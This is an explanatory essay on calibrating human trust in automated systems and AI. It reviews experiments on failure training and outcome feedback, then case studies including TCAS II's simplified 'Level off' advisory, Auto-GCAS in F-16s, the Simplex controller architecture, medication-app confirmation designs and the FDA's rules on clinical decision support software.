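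This is more encouraging than the results for explanations, perhaps because a display of the system's state often gives operators a missing fact they can act on at once. The officers of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, needed to know that the receiver had lost its satellites, not how dead reckoning works.

### Training people on failures

Trainers can let people experience a system's failures before those failures do harm. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared this with a simple warning in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). In their experiment, 24 engineering students (one later excluded) supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check its conclusions by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

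The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and they received feedback on which faults they had detected. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and failures in training |
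|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Students who followed the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen students, but the difference at the first missed fault is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second missed fault, the warned group had learned almost as much from a single real failure as the others had from training. Training of this kind is therefore most valuable where the first failure may be a disaster.

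The students who had learned that alarms could be missed were no more likely to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which false diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but not watch for missed alarms. This is good functional specificity, but it means training has to include every important kind of failure. That is possible for an aid with two functions but much harder for a chatbot that can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

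Checking doesn't guarantee that people will notice a false diagnosis either. One in five of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the readings needed to prove it wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe a similar effect, where people look at contradictory information without taking it in. They also found that failures affected users' behaviour more strongly than a run of good performance did.

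The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which includes overlooking problems that an aid misses and following its wrong advice. The first conclusion fits Bahner and colleagues' results, since practice with an aid that works perfectly may well teach people to stop checking. The second conclusion fits their results for the false diagnosis well, but is too strong for the first missed fault. They tested the students immediately after training, and nobody knows whether the extra checking would have lasted for months.

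### Letting people see the results

Users can also learn about a system by finding out whether it was right. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) compared this feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 participants in total. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, then estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. After seeing an AI's estimate, they could revise their own. Some also saw which facts most influenced the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple, and some learned after each case what the couple had decided.

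The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, as in the forecasting experiments described earlier. Feedback increased this by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations increased it by at most about half as much, which was mostly too little to distinguish from chance. Feedback also reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, but made no significant difference in the second. Explanations didn't reduce errors in either.

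Feedback made people's reactions to the AI's estimates more extreme in both directions. The share of people's estimates that moved beyond the AI's rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. When people had followed the AI and then learned that their first guess had been closer, they trusted it much less in later cases and often went against its advice.

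This is a poor way to learn from chance events. If the AI gives couples a 70% chance of a second date and is perfectly calibrated, three in ten will decide against one. A few results are also weak evidence of a system's overall accuracy. If a system is right 79% of the time, about one new user in seven will see it get at least four of the first ten cases wrong.

Moving beyond the AI's estimate could reduce error on the study's main measure, the gap between the estimate and what happened. For a couple with a 70% chance, an estimate of 70% gives an average gap of 42 percentage points, while an estimate of 100% gives a gap of 30. People's errors kept shrinking until they had moved about twice as far as they needed to match the AI. However, the researchers paid participants by squared error, which makes 70% the best estimate for such a couple. The improvement in the first experiment therefore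 doesn't necessarily mean that people had learned when to trust the AI.

A running total averages out some of the luck. In the bread shop experiment, Altintas and colleagues showed one group the AI's accumulated profit next to their own, so participants could see that the AI was earning more. This raised their trust in the AI, but they followed its suggestions on 48.2% of days, compared with 45.2% for people who had only general information about it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

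Many jobs don't provide useful feedback. A bank learns years later whether a borrower repaid, and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have.

### Is a proven record enough?

If a user sees too few results to judge a system, an organisation can collect thousands and publish the record. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that such evidence should count for more than explanations in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing medical theories have often turned out to be wrong. London concluded that doctors shouldn't give up accuracy to get a model they can interpret, and should ask for careful tests of how well a system does a defined job.

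The experiments on explanations support part of this argument, since people given reasons rarely became better at catching errors. A good trial can also make case-by-case judgement unnecessary. If an AI reads one type of scan better than doctors do, and doctors' corrections make the results worse, a hospital can decide once to use the AI's readings for all scans of that type. In that case, the argument for a less capable but more trustable system no longer applies.

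The main objection to relying on a proven record is that it supports trust only under the conditions in which it was collected. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu outbreaks from internet searches. It did well at first, but its success didn't last because its programmers hadn't anticipated changes in search algorithms, user behaviour and society. Unlike aspirin, which stays the same from year to year, an AI product may get a new model several times a year, and the old model's record is little help in predicting where the new one will fail.

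A flawless record also can't rule out rare failures. If a system handles *n* independent cases without a serious failure, the tester can be 95% sure only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A flawless record of 3,000 cases is therefore consistent with a failure rate of one in 1,000, which would mean up to 100 failures a year at a hospital that uses the system 100,000 times a year. The record may also combine easy cases with hard ones, so the hospital needs results for each type of patient as well as an average.

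People who know a simple rule can foresee some of its failures in new conditions, as the driver could with the city marathon. An organisation using a complex model would probably discover such failures only when the model's results got worse. Monitoring recent results against the original record can limit the damage if outcomes arrive soon enough.

The argument from performance is therefore strongest for stable tasks with quick and clear results. London's comparison with medicine also supports this condition, because a drug is approved for particular uses, and doctors keep reporting side effects after it is on sale. Similarly, a system's good record on one kind of scan doesn't justify trusting it on another.

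### Keeping control of a capable system

The measures so far mostly leave users with a choice between accepting an output and replacing it. Shneiderman wants designers to give users more ways to guide the system. He treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and argues that good designs can have high levels of both. A surgical robot, for example, automates fine movements while letting the surgeon make more precise incisions. He therefore objects to a common scale, proposed by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank in 1978, that has ten levels from full human control to full automation and on which more automation always means less control.

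The navigation system could similarly let a driver who knows about a street market drag the proposed route off the high street, and then find the best alternative. In the earlier formula, this would mainly improve the routes that replace rejected ones, because they would combine the driver's local knowledge with the device's calculations. It would also make a needless override less harmful, because the replacement would usually be nearly as good as the original route. A designer could achieve both improvements without making the device less capable.

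Shneiderman accepts low human control for devices such as airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene and so need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He also allows for less supervision once a design has proved itself. He reserves the combination of high human control and high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks in changing conditions, where a proven record is also least informative.

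Shneiderman's paper offers a framework and examples, with no experiment comparing designs, so it shows that the combination is sometimes possible but not how often designers can achieve it. Control also doesn't help people who don't know when they need it. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system couldn't fail, left it out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it.

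He therefore also relies on organisations. Companies can keep detailed logs, like those in aircraft flight recorders, review near misses and publish reports of failures, while regulators, auditors and insurers can check their work independently. Like the researchers who found the fault in the apartment formula, these reviewers have time to look for patterns that a busy user would miss. They can decide whether a system should be in use and within what limits, but they can't tell a pilot whether the current reading on the screen is wrong.

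### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

Some researchers, including John Lee himself, think calibrated trust is too narrow an aim. In 2023 he and Erin Chiou argued that research on calibration had neglected how people and increasingly capable automation influence each other. They proposed that designers support trusting as a continuing process by making automation respond to the person and the situation. For example, a navigation system might detect that a driver keeps avoiding a tunnel and offer to leave tunnels out of future routes.

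That could make the device more useful but, like the other adaptations discussed earlier, also harder to predict. The driver would still need to calibrate their trust in a responsive device, because they have to judge whether it has correctly interpreted the problem with the tunnel.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make a broader objection. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI correctly identifies the left path as shorter and recommends it for that reason. The hiker follows the advice, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures their head. By the usual standard, the hiker relied appropriately on a correct recommendation. But the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

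Benk and Sokol distinguish "small worlds" from "large worlds", terms from decision theory. In a small world, the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, even if the probabilities aren't. In a large world, some of these are unknown, and the person's goals may change along the way. Calibration needs a correct answer to compare the system's output with, and a large-world decision may not have one. Benk and Sokol think researchers often turn large-world problems into small-world ones to make them measurable. They suggest that AI should also help people choose a strategy, such as following a rule or delegating the decision, and work out their goals and options.

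This is a fair criticism of many of the experiments described here, in which people only decided whether to accept a price, a forecast or a label. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they don't claim that trust is irrelevant. They also concede that the quality of a decision process is hard to judge, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success after a head injury. They offer no experiment showing that the kind of help they propose improves people's decisions.

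The best reply is that calibrated trust, as Lee and See described it, covers more than whether an answer is correct, because it includes knowing the system's purpose and so which question it answers. A hiker who knew the tool compared only distances would have trusted it about distance and looked elsewhere for advice about shelter. The hiker would also need calibrated trust in an AI that helps set goals and list options, because it might leave out the option of turning back.

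A simple rule can make it easy to notice what has been left out. "Take the shorter path" plainly doesn't account for the weather. A complex system that weighs distance, slope and past accidents may give better advice on most days, but its user could easily assume that it also accounts for the weather. A designer who knows what the system leaves out can correct that assumption with a label.

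## Where have designers chosen the simpler system, and what happened?

Engineers working on airliners' collision warnings made almost exactly the trade Lee and See described. They gave up some capability because pilots were misunderstanding the more capable version. In most of the other cases below, designers limited what a machine may do on its own but left it as complicated as before.

### Four instructions become one

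TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry, tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft is about to come too close, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "Climb, climb". The pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves and have only a few seconds to begin.

Until version 7.1, one of the advisories was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly. The instruments showed whether the limit was 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute (Drozdowski, 2012, *TCAS II version 7.1*). An airliner climbing at 2,500 feet per minute, 1,500 feet below another aircraft in level flight, would reach the other's height in 36 seconds. If it slowed at once to 1,000 feet per minute, it would still be 900 feet below at that point and could keep climbing towards the height its controller assigned.

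Some pilots did the opposite and climbed or descended faster. In the example, a pilot who increases vertical speed to 4,500 feet per minute reaches the other aircraft's height in 20 seconds. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, pointed out that this was the only advisory whose spoken words did not make the required manoeuvre clear. Other pilots followed the advisory but flew past their assigned height, which often set off a second advisory for an aircraft above or below.

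According to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009), the confusing advisory made up nearly two-thirds of all advisories in European airspace. It occurred mainly when an aircraft was due to level off at a height its controller had assigned. European specialists reported that training alone had not solved the problem. EASA (2009), the European aviation regulator, told crews always to check the display, and recommended that airlines consider version 7.1 when it became available.

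Version 7.1 of TCAS II replaced all four vertical speed limits with "Level off, level off", which always means 0 feet per minute. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots from the European air traffic organisation, says the change was made because pilots had unintentionally responded wrongly to the earlier instructions.

The engineers gave up the three gentler limits. This does not reduce safety in the example, where levelling off keeps the aircraft 1,500 feet apart instead of 900. But pilots have to level off promptly rather than at the next standard height, so the new advisory interrupts some climbs that could have continued slowly. If every pilot obeyed perfectly, the old version would disturb traffic less. However, if a wrong response did 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary level-off, the old version would be worse once pilots misread more than one advisory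 in 1,000.

In version 7.1, the engineers simplified what pilots had to interpret but made the algorithm behind it more complicated. Version 7.0 had sometimes failed to reverse its advice, for instance from "climb" to "descend", when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Honeywell's *TCAS Change 7.1* explains that this could happen when one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the advisory. Version 7.1 therefore monitors whether pilots are complying and has better logic for reversals.

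The simpler advisory's benefit is harder to measure. *"Level off, level off" RA* (ACAS II Bulletin, 2014) describes two events in which pilots received it, but two examples can't show how often pilots respond wrongly. A fair comparison would count wrong responses per 100 advisories before and after the change, in similar encounters. A fall in near-collisions wouldn't be enough to show that the advisory helped, because the new reversal logic could have caused it.

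### Advice that allows for the pilot

Engineers developed ACAS X, the successor to TCAS II, by a different method but kept its advice familiar to pilots. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory described aircraft movements as probabilities and assigned penalties to bad outcomes, with by far the largest for a collision and smaller ones for an unnecessary alert or a change of advice. A computer then calculated in advance which advisory had the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stored the results in a table far too large for a pilot to learn.

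The same method can allow for pilots who respond late or not at all. Suppose one advisory prevents a collision 99.9% of the time when pilots follow it, and another 99.7% of the time. Pilots who ignore either one still avoid a collision 90% of the time. Pilots follow the second advisory 99% of the time but the first only 90%, perhaps because it contradicts what they heard a moment earlier. The first then fails about 11 times in 1,000 and the second about 4 times, but a computer programmed to assume perfect pilots would still choose the first.

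These invented figures illustrate how designers can give up a little theoretical performance for advice that people will follow, without simplifying the algorithm. But if pilots ignore an advisory more often than the designers' model assumes, the computer may no longer choose the best one, and the pilots would not have time to work that out.

### Emergency braking and supervised driving

Cars allow a comparison of outcomes between a simpler and a more capable system, although nothing suggests that carmakers developed the simpler one as a more predictable alternative. Automatic emergency braking only brakes when the car is about to hit something. Partial automation steers and controls speed continuously while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Carmakers usually include emergency braking in cars that have partial automation, but some cars have only the braking, so researchers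 can use crash records to see what partial automation adds.

Partial automation also requires drivers to decide from moment to moment whether to rely on it, while emergency braking does not. In a summary of its research, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety notes that most drivers leave emergency braking on all the time but use partial automation only occasionally (IIHS, 2024).

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied police reports from 17 American states for Nissan Rogues built for the 2017 to 2019 model years, and for BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She concentrated on motorways and similar roads, where drivers are most likely to use partial automation. For the Nissans, front-to-rear crash rates compared as follows with those of cars that had no crash avoidance features:

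| Equipment | Front-to-rear crash rate |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 49% lower |
| The same, with cruise control that keeps its distance | 54% lower |
| Partial automation (ProPILOT Assist) | 62% lower |

Cars with partial automation had about a quarter fewer of these crashes than cars with only warning and braking, but something other than the automation probably explains the difference. Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers have little use for the system because, below 37 mph, it keeps the car centred in its lane only when there is another vehicle to follow. Better headlights are one possible explanation, since Nissans with partial automation were more likely to have them and the difference was largest in the dark.

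Cicchino found no significant reduction in lane departure crashes from partial automation in the BMWs. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analysed insurance records for the same makes in 2021, had also found no significant benefit from partial automation beyond that of the other features. BMWs with warning and emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and those that also had distance-keeping cruise control had 25% fewer. The cruise control may not explain the difference, because Cicchino found that emergency braking in the second group used a camera as well as radar.

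She concluded that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, which is a weaker claim than saying it doesn't prevent them. Neither study could show whether the system was on at the time of a crash, and newer versions may work better. The results also don't prove that poor supervision cancelled out a benefit. Emergency braking already prevents up to half of rear-end crashes, and partial automation uses similar sensors, so it may fail in many of the same situations as emergency braking. Poor supervision is still a plausible part of the explanation. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that many systems don't adequately check whether the driver is looking at the road.

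Emergency braking has worked well, but its limited capability is not the reason. According to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, a warning alone reduces rear-end crashes by 27% and a warning with automatic braking reduces them by about half, so adding braking nearly doubles the benefit. Improvements to the system have also helped. In results that MITRE (2025) published for a road safety partnership, emergency braking reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in cars from 2021 to 2023.

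Adding more single-purpose functions can also help. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) describes HLDI's study of six feature bundles in Mazdas. Cars with emergency braking alone had 13% fewer property damage claims, while those with the largest bundle had 39% fewer. The larger bundles came in newer cars with improved versions of the older features, so not all of the gain came from adding functions. Emergency braking in reverse made a noticeable difference, but an alert for tired drivers made none. Most of these functions intervene briefly in one kind of emergency, so a driver can have several without much more to supervise.

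The Mazdas gained capability but left the driving to a person, whereas Waymo's robotaxis do all the driving and no one in the car supervises. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same four cities, counting only crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police. They had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers would have had roughly 200 over the same distance. The rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

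Waymo's results can't be compared directly with Cicchino's, because its robotaxis drive in different places and are compared with all human drivers, including tired and drunk ones. The results still show that a very complex system can do well when it doesn't depend on passengers trusting it the right amount at every moment. Lee and See's argument for simplicity applies much better to partial automation, which still depends on a person to catch its mistakes.

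### When no pilot could act in time

In fighter aircraft, designers moved from a simpler system to a more powerful one. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged F-16 into the ground because they have lost their sense of direction or passed out during a hard turn. Earlier systems only warned the pilot, who then had to recover the aircraft. A pilot who has passed out can't respond to a warning, and a conscious one may ignore it after too many false alarms or pull up incorrectly.

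The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of the aircraft, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 G (five times the force of gravity), then gives control back. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a presentation on air safety, reports that work on the system had begun by 1983 and that it met "fierce resistance" from pilots. Their resistance mattered because pilots can switch the system off.

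Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe three design principles, ranked in this order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid a collision with the ground.

Preventing collisions, the system's main purpose, therefore has the lowest priority. The second principle requires the system to wait until a pilot would no longer consider its intervention a nuisance, even though acting earlier would leave a larger safety margin. Giving up some margin can save more pilots if it persuades them to leave the system on. Engineers designed Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98% of the collisions seen in the past. If pilots had it on in 95% of dangerous situations, it would prevent about 93% of collisions. A perfect system that pilots found so annoying that they had it on in only half of those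 situations would prevent 50%.

To find out how long the system should wait, researchers had test pilots fly towards the ground under different conditions and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The researchers called the result a "nuisance budget", meaning the time between when an automatic pull-up stops being a nuisance and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground.

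Earlier systems had used height above the ground instead of time. At 300 metres, an aircraft descending at 200 metres per second is 1.5 seconds from impact, while one descending at 50 metres per second is 6 seconds from impact. A system that always acted at that height could be too late for the first pilot and a nuisance to the second.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about what made them trust Auto-GCAS. Avoiding false alarms mattered most. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its pull-up was the one they had learned in training. Finally, two arrow-shaped marks on the display moved towards each other as the danger grew, so pilots could tell when the system was about to act.

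The designers made it easy for pilots to foresee when the system would act and what it would do. Pilots needed to know this, but they didn't need to understand the calculations. The researchers don't say whether the engineers gave up a better manoeuvre to use a familiar one, so it's unclear whether Auto-GCAS is a case of choosing a simpler manoeuvre for the pilots' sake.

Test pilots had unusually good chances to learn about the system, and interviews can't show how much each feature contributed to their trust. Lyons and colleagues also warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively and use the marks to judge how low they can go, which would bring back some of the danger the system was meant to remove.

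The evidence from actual flights is encouraging but limited. ASASI's presentation counted four confirmed saves by 2017. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes one, in which a pilot passed out during a training flight and the system rolled the aircraft upright. A better explanation or a plainer warning would not have helped an unconscious pilot. A fuller comparison would need the number of these crashes per flight hour on similar missions, with and without the system.

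### A simple controller in reserve

Auto-GCAS leaves the flying to a pilot until almost the last moment, then uses one well-tested manoeuvre. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a similar arrangement for systems in which a complicated program rather than a person does the ordinary work. His Simplex architecture combines a complex controller that performs well but nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them.

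The rule lets the complex controller carry on only while the simple one could still keep the system safe. Imagine a drone flying straight at a wall. The complex controller can speed it up by at most 5 metres per second every second, and the simple controller does nothing but brake, at the same rate. The switch checks the drone's position and speed every tenth of a second. Before each check is over, it has to allow for the worst the complex controller could do before the next one, which is to accelerate as hard as possible towards the wall. The drone is safe for another tenth of a second if

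distance to wall > vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b

Here v is the drone's speed, t is the time between checks, a is the drone's maximum acceleration and b is the simple controller's braking rate. The first two terms are the distance the drone could cover before the next check. The last term is the distance it would then need to stop.

At 10 metres per second, the distances are 1.025 and 11.025 metres, about 12 metres in total. The complex controller keeps flying the drone when it is 15 metres from the wall, but at 12 metres the simple controller takes over and brakes. At 20 metres per second, the switch has to happen about 44 metres from the wall. Switching at one metre would be easier to explain, but by then the simple controller couldn't stop the drone.

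Simplex loses performance only near the edge of what is safe, and the size of the loss depends on how good the simple controller is. If that controller could brake only half as hard, Simplex would have to switch to it about 23 metres from the wall when travelling at 10 metres per second, which would leave the complex controller less room to work in. A simple controller that is too basic can therefore prevent the system from using much of the complex controller's ability.

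Sha used the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. He argued that the aircraft should fly under the normal controller but stay within conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable. The example supports the design in principle, but it doesn't measure how many failures the secondary controller prevented.

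With Simplex, engineers have to verify the simple controller, the switch and everything they depend on, including the sensors, but nobody has to judge each of the complex controller's decisions. If the drone measures its distance from the wall wrongly, the switch may act too late for the simple controller to help. A person who has to take over afterwards also needs to know that the switch has happened, or they could be confused, as with any other hidden change of mode.

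Engineers can apply the rule to a drone because they can define exactly what counts as unsafe and calculate whether braking will prevent it. A program that drafts contracts has no measurement of danger comparable to the drone's distance from a wall. A designer can restrict which actions such a program may take, but can't prove that a simple backup will prevent every bad clause.

### Asking first or allowing an undo

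When a machine cannot calculate when to stop, designers can leave the decision to the user. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compared three versions of a prototype that recognises medicines and records when people take them. The first asked the user to confirm before it recorded anything. The second recorded the medicine automatically but let the user undo the entry. The third started recognition itself and recorded the result with no routine chance to confirm or undo it.

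All three versions used the same recognition process, so the designers reduced the machine's authority without reducing its accuracy. Participants used each version, with placebos or empty containers, to take a medicine on time, respond to a reminder and deal with a warning about the wrong medicine. You and Zhou recruited 53 people, of whom 32 tried all three versions. The scores below run from 1 to 5, and the trust and control scores come from the 27 people who answered every question on those subjects.

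| | Confirm first | Record, with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Interruption | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

People preferred both the undo and confirmation versions to full automation, even though full automation interrupted them least. The difference between undo and confirmation was not statistically significant, so the ranking gives no clear reason to choose undo over confirmation. Full automation also scored low on control partly because of the questions themselves, one of which asked whether users could easily undo or override the system's actions.

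Of the 11 older adults interviewed, five preferred full automation, three undo and three confirmation. Some of those who wanted full automation had poor memory or found small screens difficult, so each confirmation was one more thing to remember or press. Others worried about where the system sent their data, which an undo button doesn't address. A designer who relied on the average ranking would choose badly for many of the people most likely to need the system.

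The choice also depends on how well people notice mistakes. Suppose someone takes four pills a day and the system misidentifies one in 100. Over a year, that person would either confirm all 1,460 entries or, with an undo button, correct about 15. Undo takes much less effort, but it works only if the person spots the 15 wrong entries without a prompt. Someone who has to confirm every entry may start pressing the button without looking. You and Zhou did not establish which problem is worse, because they measured opinions in a single session and did not test how people responded to differences in accuracy.

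One suggestion is to match the user's control to the risk of each action. A system could send routine reminders by itself, record a dose but let the user undo the entry, and ask before changing a prescription. This is sensible because a user can undo a mistaken record but not a dose already taken. Users then have to remember which actions need their approval, so the designer should keep those rules few and consistent.

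### Medical advice that a doctor can review

Regulators can also encourage developers to choose advice that people can check. American law treats much medical software as a device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. It makes an exception for some software that supports the decisions of doctors and other health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

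- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on them.

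The last condition is close to what Bainbridge asked for in the control room. According to The National Law Review, the FDA now also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can review its advice. A doctor who needs ten minutes to follow a calculation may not have time to do so when a patient has stopped breathing.

The rule doesn't require a simple algorithm. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide the intended use, the patients it is for, the information it needs, and a plain account of how its developers built and validated the algorithm. Another law firm, Katten, adds that the doctor should receive relevant facts about the patient, including what is unknown. A developer could provide all this for a points score or a machine-learned predictor, although a doctor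 can recalculate only the score by hand.

Simplicity isn't always enough. A simple rule that analyses a heartbeat trace fails the first condition, even if a doctor can easily follow it. A score based on age and a few blood pressure readings from separate visits could pass if it also meets the other three conditions.

Developers have two routes. They can make the basis of the advice reviewable, so that a doctor can judge it in each case, and stay outside device regulation if the software meets the other conditions. Or they can offer advice that professionals can't review in this way and accept that the FDA may require evidence that the product is safe and effective. A developer might choose a slightly less accurate score because the first route is cheaper, even if doctors would use both systems equally well. The developer would then be choosing simplicity for legal reasons, which would not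 show that simplicity improves care.

The rule would also be hard to judge by comparing patients' results under the two routes, because software that reads scans does a different job from software that recommends a drug dose. A better test would be to give doctors the same kind of advice with and without the information needed to review it, and compare which recommendations they reject. Under the rule, developers only have to make review possible, and in the apartment experiments, seeing the formula didn't help people correct a bad price.
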